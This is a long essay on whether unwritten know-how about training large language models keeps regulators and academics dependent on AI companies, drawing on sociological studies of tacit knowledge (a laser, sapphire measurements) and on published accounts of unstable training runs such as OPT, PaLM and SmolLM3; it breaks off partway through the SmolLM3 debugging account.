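# Tacit knowledge of large-scale model training as a barrier to outside expertise

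## The claim, and how a large model is trained

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people have not passed on in writing, or cannot, and that others gain through practice or personal contact with someone who has it. It matters for AI because only a few companies train the most capable models. These frontier developers publish some of what they know about training and withhold the rest, some of which people may be able to learn only by doing the work. If this tacit part is large and important, regulators and academics who have never trained such a model may be unable to judge what the companies tell them.

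In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI, and that nobody outside the industry knew the technology well enough to say what its "reasonable boundaries" should be. Hetzner (2023) reported his remarks in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. Schmidt wanted the leading companies to reach an agreement among themselves instead. By December 2024 he had changed his mind about who should decide. Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that government had a role and that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions". These later remarks do not address whether outsiders can understand the technology.

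Practitioners make the claim with less politics and more detail. Hugging Face, a company that builds open models, datasets and tools, published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a very long guide to training a language model. The team describe how they made SmolLM3, a small model, and begin by complaining that published research reports "only show what worked" and that hindsight makes every decision in them look obvious. The reports leave out the late-night debugging and the bugs that spoil a run unnoticed. Tunstall, who leads the company's post-training team, goes further in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the paper.

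The Hugging Face team recommend practice as the remedy. They call training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and write that a group that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. They base this on their own series of models and on the quick releases of Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese model developers. The team are well placed to know, but nobody measured the effect, and groups that release often may also have more chips and staff. The guide itself fits the claim slightly awkwardly, because the team went to great trouble to write their experience down and so evidently think readers can learn some of it that way.

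### The argument

Spelled out, the claim becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Judging frontier AI competently requires know-how about training and about elicitation, which is the work of getting a trained model to show the full extent of an ability.
2. Much of that know-how is unpublished.
3. People can gain the unpublished part only by doing the work, or by working beside those who do.
4. Regulators and academics do neither.

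Therefore regulators and academics must rely on the developers' word, and this reliance gives the developers standing in the making of rules.

The closest published match to the claim is von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. He writes that the expertise needed to govern frontier technology is almost entirely inside the regulated companies, that anticipating new risks may be possible only for people close to frontier development, and that regulators who cannot evaluate claims independently come to depend on the firms they oversee. He treats this as a danger to public accountability, not as a reason to let companies write the rules. The obstacles he lists are small budgets, better salaries in the private sector, and intellectual-property rights that keep information from regulators. None of these is tacit knowledge, and more money and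 a legal right to see documents would do much to remove them.

Know-how may be unpublished for reasons other than that it can be gained only by doing. Some of it could be written down but is kept secret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models scored on internal tests, but disclose little of this. Other knowledge is missing because it costs too much to get. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with costs growing about 3.5-fold a year, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers cannot afford to repeat an experiment at that price, even when they know how. Only gaps in the literature that secrecy and expense don't explain would support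 the argument in its strong form.

The claim also depends heavily on what "requires" means. An outsider might have enough know-how to check that a company ran the tests it promised, but not enough to tell whether a low score on a hacking test means that the model cannot hack or that somebody ran the test badly.

The conclusion has two parts, that governments should defer to developers on the facts and that they should let the industry regulate itself, and a government could accept the first while still writing the rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how governments might regulate frontier AI, gives several reasons against self-regulation, including the gap between developers' incentives and the public interest, the harm to third parties, and the claim of democratic governments to a say over a technology likely to transform society. None of these reasons depends on who knows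 most about training. In practice the two parts are harder to separate, because a government that must take a company's word on whether a rule is feasible has already given up some of its power to write that rule.

### From raw text to a tested model

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training consists of adjusting these parameters. SmolLM3 has 3 billion of them, and the largest models have a trillion or more.

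A large language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss.

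Developers and data workers start by collecting text from across the internet, removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and choosing a data mixture, the proportions in which web text, code, mathematics and other sources enter training. For the first stage of SmolLM3's training, the Hugging Face team used 75% English text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Raising one share lowers the others, so improving a model's coding may weaken its French. These choices also matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and they note that companies usually limit what they disclose about their datasets.

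Before committing to a mixture or a design, a team runs ablations, which are smaller experiments that change one choice to see whether it helps. The standard ablation at Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, about a day and a half. The team ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging, including a restart of the main run, used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run itself. If published reports show only what worked, most of what a team learns from this work stays with the team. Much of it could be published, though, because listing failed experiments is tedious but possible.

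The main run, or pre-training, comes next. A training run continuously adjusts a model's parameters on data. Bengio and colleagues say that pre-training at the frontier takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens took nearly a month on 384 chips. At intervals, the engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a failure or branch off a side experiment. They also watch the loss, which should fall smoothly, and worry about loss spikes, which are sudden rises from which a model may or may not recover. Interpreting the loss takes some background knowledge. For example, training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable.

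How far each update moves the parameters depends on the learning rate. The Hugging Face team compared four values on their 1-billion-parameter model. The highest, 0.05, ruined the run almost at once, the lowest, 0.0001, made progress too slowly, and the two in between did about equally well. For SmolLM3 itself, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 in shorter runs, but the team chose 0.0002 because they feared instability over a long run. No formula dictated that choice, and it is a small example of what practitioners mean by judgement, although the team could explain it in a sentence afterwards.

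Developers also vary the learning rate over the course of a run, and a published recipe may not explain why they chose a particular schedule. DeepSeek changed its schedule from one model to the next, and Hugging Face notes that the technical reports for V2 and V3 include no ablations on the changes. Readers can copy the new schedule, but they cannot tell whether DeepSeek's engineers based it on unpublished experiments or a hunch, and only the hunch would be a candidate for tacit knowledge.

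Nobody can afford to repeat a run of this size just to try other settings, so developers lean on scaling laws. These are empirical relationships between the scale of training and the performance that results. Researchers train a range of smaller models, plot the results on logarithmic axes, where the points tend to lie near a straight line, and extend the line to the size they want. The usual measure of scale is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which engineers approximate as

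*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For SmolLM3 this comes to 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²³ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as *From Principles to Rules* notes, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to pick out models with systemic risk. The run behind the most detailed practitioner's account is thus about a fiftieth of the size at which that category begins, which is a reason for care in reading frontier practice off it.

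Scaling laws are thoroughly documented know-how. The published version has been wrong, but any outsider could read both the mistake and its correction. The original laws, by Kaplan and colleagues, favoured large models over long training, and OpenAI's GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found a flaw in the method. Their revised laws implied 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of that size, about twelve times as many.

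The main run produces a base model, a text predictor with broad knowledge, which post-training turns into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, and they report that capability improvements have increasingly come from techniques applied after the main run. Someone whose hands-on experience stops at pre-training may therefore lack a growing part of the practical knowledge.

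Developers test a model throughout training. During post-training, they typically alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results satisfy them. The way a test is set up heavily affects how able the model appears, even when the questions stay the same. For example, models early in training struggle to choose among lettered options, so the Hugging Face team scored their small ablations by which answer the model rated most probable, without showing it the options. To test a finished model, the tester must also supply a harness, the software around the model that provides its tools, memory and instructions. A poor harness can hide an ability that a better one would bring out. Under the argument, expertise therefore requires know-how about elicitation as well as training.

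### Who counts as an outsider

Here, an outsider is a regulator, academic or independent evaluator who has not worked on a frontier training run. Many academics do train models. Stanford's Marin team, for instance, compared many optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters, in work that Hugging Face recommends to its readers. The premise is therefore limited to experience at the largest scale, which outsiders lack and often do not have the means to get. According to Bengio and colleagues, independent researchers frequently have too little computing power, money and infrastructure to study training as effectively as company researchers do, and leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

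Hugging Face's engineers have trained a long series of models. They started after GPT-3 appeared, because they feared that only a few industry laboratories would know how to train large models. Dozens of contributors then spent a year building BLOOM, an open model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. That is far more practice than most regulators will ever have, but it is not experience of a current frontier run.

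A former laboratory engineer who now works for a government institute is also a mixed case. She has done the work, so the premise is false of her, though it may still be true of her colleagues. She can recognise an implausible account of a training run. But she no longer sees what her old employer is doing, her knowledge has been going out of date since she left, and she may have a duty to keep the most useful parts confidential. Much depends on whether her colleagues learn from her. Von Knebel, writing about secondments and other temporary exchanges, warns that access to expertise can deepen a regulator's dependence when the regulator builds no capacity of its own. An institute that hires one such engineer and does nothing more will rely on her word instead of the company's.

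## What sociologists mean by tacit knowledge

The argument depends largely on its third premise, that people can gain some know-how only by doing the work or by working beside those who do. The idea behind this premise comes from the study of laboratory science, and Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, set it out first. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

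Polanyi was interested in what goes on in the mind of someone exercising a skill. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells one of his examples, a carpenter driving in a nail. The carpenter attends to the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, but that awareness guides his hand. Polanyi went on to claim that all knowledge has a tacit background, and that words, formulae and maps mean nothing to someone who brings no tacit understanding to them. This may well be true, but it is too general to help here. A tax inspector reading a company's accounts also relies on tacit understanding, but nobody takes this as a reason to let companies audit themselves. The argument about AI requires a narrower kind of tacit knowledge, which competent people in one group have, equally competent people in another group lack, and written accounts do not convey.

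Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has spent much of his career studying tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi when he submitted his first paper, and that a referee had to tell him he was writing about tacit knowledge. He is less interested in what happens in one person's head than in how a skill passes from one laboratory to another. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) counts knowledge as tacit if it "cannot be, or has not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The words "has not been" extend the definition to knowledge that somebody could write down tomorrow.

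### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but electricity then tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians prevented arcs by using pulses too short for one to build up and sending them across the axis of the laser. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, so expense did not keep other physicists from having one. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

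Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building the laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he visited laboratories that were building it and asked each for the names of others, which led him to seven, two run by the government and five in universities. To check for others, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles, but found none. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The case suited his purpose because he could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser worked.

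Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser, and many failed at first and had to go back for more help. People who had not built the laser themselves could not teach others to build it. Two of Collins's respondents described trying to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985) adds that some learners failed even after contact with a successful builder who seemed to hold nothing back, and that scientists could not tell whether they had acquired the skill until they tried to use it.

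Part of the explanation is ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. British physicists, who saw each other as competitors, let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered nothing. This protected their knowledge, because the visitors did not know which questions to ask.

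The builders also failed to understand their own machines. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian physicist spotted this only because of his earlier experience. Another laboratory passed on its electrode design as a set of equations, which implied that the metal had to match the curves very closely. One group found the shapes impossible to make and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The equations were explicit knowledge, but they did harm because they gave a false impression of how much precision the job needed.

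Collins was careful not to overgeneralize his result. He had picked a field likely to illustrate his thesis, one so new that the physicists could have learned little of the relevant skill as students. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. While he was writing, a journal published unusually full instructions for one version, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from them, but first telephoned the people who wrote the article and then changed the electrode material. Other physicists could soon buy a laser instead of building one, because two Canadian firms had bought rights to the design and were manufacturing it. One British laboratory did so after failing to build its own, and could then use a laser without knowing how to make one.

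### The sapphire measurements

Collins's second case took much longer to resolve. For about 20 years, a team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University claimed to have measured extremely high quality factors in sapphire. The quality factor, or *Q*, describes how slowly a vibrating object loses its energy. It can be written as

*Q* = π × *f* × *τ*

where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *τ* the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, Moscow's highest figure of 4 × 10⁸ corresponds to a *τ* of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got a *Q* above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

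The discrepancy mattered to physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors, who needed mirrors with a very high *Q*. If the Russians were right, sapphire was the best material known. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement and failed.

To measure *Q*, an experimenter hangs the crystal from a thread looped round its middle, puts it in a chamber, pumps out the air and sets the crystal vibrating with an electric field. The experimenter then switches off the field and uses a laser to track the vibration as it dies away. Energy can leak out through the thread, the clamp that holds the thread, or the remaining air. Mistakes therefore tend to make *Q* too low, and very little short of cheating would make it too high, which made the Russians' high reading more credible. But their crystals might have been special. The Russians did nothing to rule this out,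 and suggested that the sapphire might have been developed for military use. A low reading in Glasgow could mean poor sapphire, poor technique or a false claim from Moscow. In fiercely disputed fields, this kind of uncertainty leads to what sociologists call the experimenter's regress.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. Chekhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire which he said was capable of a high *Q*, and over three weeks the Glasgow physicists tried it in 20 suspensions, at several pressures each. The highest *Q* they measured was about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed Chekhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

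The Glasgow group continued to believe Chekhov. In the summer of 1999, he came back with another piece of sapphire, and in mid-June, after another week of work, they measured a *Q* above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America. By September, a member of the group had reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian there, although he had been present during Chekhov's visits.

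Most of what the Glasgow physicists had learned sounds simple. They first learned to be patient. Before the visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same *Q*, they had been tempted to accept it as the true value. Chekhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed such a result. He also hung the crystal on the shortest thread he could. When one of a thread's natural frequencies matches the crystal's, energy drains into the thread. A short thread's frequencies are further apart, so a match is less likely and fewer set-ups are wasted. The Glasgow group had used longer threads, like those planned for the full-size detectors. They had also spent about two and a half hours pumping out the air before each run. Chekhov halved this time by accepting a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs and saving the best one for the final measurement.

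Other parts of the method were harder to put into words. The Russians had written in a book on their methods that a film of fat, such as pork fat, between thread and crystal was important, but they could not tell readers how much to use. Too much grease let the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist told Collins that there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much". Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow group copied him, they found that only some of them had suitable skin, and they began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

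Collins draws most attention to the order of events. Scientists usually say that repeating a result creates trust in it, but the Glasgow group trusted the Russians' result about a year before repeating it. Otherwise they would have had little reason to continue after so many failures. Their trust had some basis, since they had watched Chekhov correctly predict which changes to the apparatus would improve the reading and which would make it worse. Even so, Collins remarks that people would take the same series of failures and excuses almost as a disproof if the claim were about the paranormal. This is an awkward precedent for oversight, because the Glasgow physicists judged the claim partly by judging the man who made it, and he was a fellow scientist who did not need a regulator to approve a product.

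The case is also weaker evidence for the necessity of contact than it first appears. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian results, using a tungsten wire instead of the thread. Collins accepts that scientists can repeat a difficult measurement by inventing their own method. Contact is the normal way, and probably a quicker one, but a determined group can sometimes manage without it.

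Collins thought it would help if scientists made a small addition to their write-ups, reporting how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts a practised team still needs. A reader who knows that a result took 165 runs is less likely to give up after 20. Hugging Face's guide to training SmolLM3 comes close to this, since it counts the team's ablations and describes the restart of the training run.

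### Five kinds, and how they become routine

In his paper on sapphire, Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass to each other through personal contact, then uses them to analyse the case.

Concealed knowledge is what a scientist does not want to tell another, or what a journal has no room to print. The British laser builders concealed knowledge when they answered only the questions they were asked. Collins finds this kind philosophically uninteresting because it goes unpublished only through a decision or a lack of space.

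Mismatched salience can occur even when nobody wants to hide anything. A difficult experiment has countless features that might matter, and two groups may attend to different ones, so one group may not realise that the other needs a detail it doesn't know to ask about. The length of the thread was such a detail. The Russian book contained a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, but a reader could easily assume it was not drawn to scale.

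Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by showing or pointing but not by words, diagrams or photographs, such as the right amount of grease. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that makes an experiment work, though the experimenter does not know that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit without either person noticing. Collins's example is the varnish that Stradivari used on his violins. Stradivari passed it on to his apprentices, and experts had only just recognised its importance when Collins was writing.

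The fifth kind, uncognizable knowledge, covers abilities such as speaking one's native language. People do this without knowing how, and learn it by living among others who do it. Philosophers disagree about whether science will one day explain such abilities completely, but Collins argues that the answer makes no difference to experimenters now. He saw no sign that this kind of knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already spoke the same broad "language of science". Something similar may apply to AI. An academic who trains small models shares most of a frontier engineer's language, while a ministry lawyer may not, so the academic could be closer to the engineer than to the lawyer, even though both are outsiders.

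A real skill can fit several of these categories or be hard to place. Collins puts the greasing of the thread under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge, and he is not sure whether the choice of vacuum was concealed knowledge or mismatched salience.

He also describes four routes by which an esoteric procedure becomes routine:

1. People talk and visit, and what was obvious to one group becomes obvious to others. This takes care of concealed and ostensive knowledge and of mismatched salience.
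2. Science advances, and researchers discover why an unexplained habit works. They can then write it down.
3. Contact spreads the skill through a whole community while it is still tacit, much as a language spreads among people who could not state its grammar.
4. Somebody packages the procedure in a machine or a "turnkey" method, and users no longer need the skill. The firms that sold TEA lasers did this.

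In the third route, a skill can become common without anyone writing it down, because enough people have moved between laboratories. Collins still expects tacit knowledge to persist, because a developing science keeps producing new experiments that nobody fully understands yet. A group that relies on publications could master the techniques of two years ago and still lack the current ones.

### Relational, somatic and collective

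In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins replaced the five kinds with three, sorted by what would have to change before someone could make the knowledge explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it. People are keeping secrets, or have not realised that someone else needs telling. They could make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge exists because of the limits of human bodies and brains. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how, but scientists could in principle work out the mechanics and build a machine that does it. Collective tacit knowledge depends on the judgement of a society or group, which shifts with the context. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what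 people expect of bread. He does not think anyone can make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he grants that some future discovery might change that.

Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives everyday examples from medicine. In one, a doctor fails to notice that a patient is annoyed at having to wait. This tacit knowledge is relational, because the patient could simply say so. The same patient cannot report exactly how her rash has changed, because she cannot feel small changes in temperature or antibodies. This knowledge is somatic, and an instrument could supply it. When another patient says that her new doctor is kinder than the last one, she relies on collective knowledge of what counts as kindness in a doctor, which no formula captures. Henry recorded consultations and then interviewed doctors and patients about the recordings. Most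 of the tacit knowledge that came up in the interviews was relational, consisting of things people had merely failed to notice at the time.

Collins similarly admits that his early work did not distinguish the three kinds of tacit knowledge, and that much of what the TEA-laser builders knew was relational. The most famous evidence that scientists cannot learn a technique from written accounts is therefore largely about knowledge that someone could have written down.

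He also explains that he took so long to see this because the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has or lacks them. An engineer who says that people can learn to train large models only by doing it is probably reporting her experience accurately. But her experience would be the same whether the missing knowledge was impossible to put into words or had just never been written down, so we cannot tell from her testimony which is true.

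### Not worth writing down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer what they call a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They complain that their colleagues use "tacit" for anything that nobody has written down. Their scheme, which Kimble goes through in detail, first divides knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what they cannot articulate at all. Cowan and his coauthors set the last group aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the middle one.

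Within the middle group, Cowan and his colleagues look for a "codebook", meaning any accepted record or standard that members of a group could consult. Sometimes none exists, and sometimes the members learned it years ago and know it so well that they never open it. In the second case, a visiting sociologist sees them working without a text and wrongly concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and his colleagues think that many studies of tacit knowledge make this mistake.

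Some economists explain the absence of a codebook by the costs and benefits of writing one. Somebody has to develop the vocabulary, settle disagreements about it, write the text and keep it up to date. Kimble, drawing on other economists, adds that this investment is more worthwhile where the subject is stable than where the shared understanding keeps shifting. Firms also have a reason not to write things down, because a competitor can copy a written procedure more easily than a habit. On this view, firms in a fast-moving and competitive industry would leave a great deal unwritten even if all of it could be written. AI is such an industry, so the fact that a developer's engineers carry much of their knowledge in their heads is poor evidence that it could not be written down.

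The economists' critics accept that much unwritten knowledge could be written down, but deny that this transfers the skill. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, object that Cowan and his colleagues do not distinguish knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how). Someone who has read everything about swimming may still be unable to swim. Johnson and colleagues also argue that most useful knowledge mixes the tacit and the codified, and they reject the assumption that codification is always progress. Kimble gives an example from Xerox, where early attempts to manage knowledge recorded how the company thought people should work and left out what they had learned from practice, which later proved vital.

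A more philosophical reply, which Kimble takes from Paul Duguid, is that a codebook needs a reader who can interpret it. If a second codebook explains the first, something must explain the second, and the chain ends only with a person who already understands. This argument, which is also Polanyi's, shows that no text is enough for a reader who knows nothing, but it does not show that a text is insufficient for a reader who already has most of the relevant background, as the physicists in Glasgow did.

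Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The "codification debate" revisited*, argue that the two sides had reached an impasse, and propose to resolve it by distinguishing between types of tacit knowledge before asking whether people can codify it. Evidence from industry supports this approach. Balconi (2002), in *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry*, studied steel, semiconductors and mechanical engineering over two decades in which firms codified much of their technology. Tacit knowledge remained crucial, but it came to complement a codified base, and consisted of such things as rules of thumb for solving problems and skill in interpreting data. If AI follows the same path, the recipes for training will end up in documents and software, and the remaining tacit knowledge will be the ability to tell what has gone wrong when a recipe fails.

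The economists seem right that knowledge can be unwritten and still be possible to write down, and the critics seem right that someone who reads a written account may still be unable to do the job. In the case of AI, a document can supply know-what, which may be enough for a regulator who wants to know what a developer did, but a regulator who has to repeat the work also needs know-how.

### Three barriers and their remedies

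Secrecy, cost and tacitness are hard to tell apart from the outside, but they have different remedies, so what removes a barrier shows which kind it is. Suppose an outsider receives every document, log and line of code that the experts have. If she can now do the task, the barrier was secrecy. If she knows what to do but lacks the chips or the staff, the barrier is cost. If she has both the records and the money but still fails until she has practised, or has worked beside someone who can do the task, she was missing tacit knowledge.

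A visitor to a laboratory can learn what its members deliberately left out of their papers as well as what they could not express. When a British group got its laser working after a visit, that success alone did not show which kind of knowledge the visitors had brought home. The sapphire case is better evidence of tacit knowledge. The Russians had published on their method and were demonstrating it freely, and the Glasgow group had its own apparatus, yet the Glasgow physicists still needed about a year and a second visit. Even then, some of what they learned, such as using a shorter thread, could have been explained in a letter.

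Money also matters because it pays for practice. An outsider with a large enough budget could teach herself what the developers know by training one model after another. At the frontier, a single run costs so much that almost no one can afford to learn this way. Cost and tacitness are still separate barriers, because an outsider who received a grant would not be competent until she had practiced.

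If even one group succeeds from documents alone, the documents contained enough knowledge for people with that group's background, but if a group fails, the knowledge may be tacit or the documents may be incomplete. One of the laser physicists described his own practice as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and a company could do the same with a regulator.

The test is also strict. Even if DeepSeek's engineers changed their learning-rate schedule on a hunch, the hunch would count as tacit knowledge only if they chose well for reasons they could not state, and if outsiders with the same records and chips kept choosing worse.

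## Keeping a large training run stable

Several teams have published detailed records of training runs that went wrong. These records are a good test of the third premise because they show what the engineers did not know when the trouble began, how they found out, and whether they could explain it afterwards. But the records are biased, because most come from teams that wanted to share them, and they leave out whatever the engineers could not put into words.

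### Why runs fail

Hardware faults are the easiest cause to understand. Thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one broken machine stops them all. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, calculates that if a machine fails about once a year, a job that uses 16,000 of them will fail about 44 times a day. He lists 419 failures in 54 days for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, about one every three hours, and says the system recovered from 99% of them automatically. Some faults produce no error message. In May 2026, one of Foreman's own jobs stopped producing output after step 37. A watchdog program waited 30 minutes, then automatically killed the job, replaced a machine without confirming it was faulty, and restarted the run.

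Other failures come from the way computers store numbers. To save time and memory, engineers do much of the arithmetic in 16-bit formats. The older format, fp16, cannot hold a number above about 65,000, and anything larger overflows to infinity and corrupts every calculation that uses it. A newer format, bf16, has a far wider range but keeps fewer digits. A 104-billion-parameter model that preceded BLOOM diverged on every training attempt, meaning its loss rose and did not come back down. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) mainly blame fp16 and dirty data. For BLOOM, the engineers switched to bf16, cleaned the data and added a normalising layer, and Bekman and Foreman describe a nearly perfect run with a single spike. Because the team made all three changes together, it is hard to tell how much each helped.

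A third cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which earlier tokens matter to the current one. The model computes a query *q* for the current token and a key *k* for each token it might attend to. Both are lists of *d* numbers. The attention score is

*s* = *q*·*k* / √*d*

The model then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, giving weights that add up to 1. If the queries and keys grow during training, the scores grow too, until one token gets nearly all the weight and training can fail. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. They found that the scores grew because the queries and keys became larger, not because their directions became more similar.

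Finally, a run can have a software bug that neither stops it nor causes a spike in the loss. The model still learns, but less well than it should, and an engineer watching the loss sees nothing wrong.

### Meta's OPT-175B and Google's PaLM

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, along with the engineers' logbook. Training took two months on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts, which it attributes to hardware failures, and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. This was laborious, but it relied more on ordinary systems engineering than on any special feel for language models.

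The loss also diverged, although the team had largely copied GPT-3's published settings to avoid this. The engineers found that the run could recover if they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to choose the checkpoint. OPT's weights were in fp16, which rounds very small numbers to zero. To prevent this, engineers multiply the loss by a scaling factor, which the software lowers whenever a number grows too large for fp16. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when this factor collapsed to zero and the final layer's outputs, called activations, suddenly grew. They therefore looked for restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

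The OPT team tried other changes during the run. Early on, they tightened gradient clipping, which limits how much any one batch of data can change the parameters, from 1.0 to 0.3, and this helped. Switching to a simpler optimizer didn't help, because progress soon stalled. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others. OPT's final learning-rate schedule partly reflected these repairs.

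The training loss of Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year, spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that triggered it.

Google's procedure could get a run past a spike without anyone knowing what had caused it. Later work suggests that the cause is more complicated than a bad batch. Bekman and Foreman warn that anyone who inspects the batch before a spike will probably find nothing unusual in it, because the problem often starts many steps earlier. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tried a similar remedy on small models they had deliberately made unstable. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed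 the spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state.

### SmolLM3 and the restart after a trillion tokens

Hugging Face's engineers met four problems with SmolLM3 that their ablations had not revealed.

Within hours of launch, the training speed collapsed. The shared storage was running out of room and had begun to evict parts of the 24-terabyte dataset, so the engineers copied the data onto each machine's own disks. The speed still dropped at intervals, even on a single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault. The engineers traced the drops to the dataloader, the software that feeds text to the chips. It built an index that grew with the number of training steps, so the slowdown had barely appeared in short test runs. They replaced the dataloader with the one from their previous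 model, SmolLM2.

The loss then looked noisier than before. This reminded the team of a bug from years earlier, in which the software shuffled documents but not the sequences within a batch. They checked and found that the new dataloader was reading each document from beginning to end, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data and relaunched.

The run then went smoothly for two days, and the loss fell as expected. But at around 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse on tests than the smaller SmolLM2 had at the same point in training. The team had already tested every change to the data and the design, which left a few software differences as possible causes. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, a method of splitting a model's weight matrices across chips. SmolLM3 needed two chips, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one.

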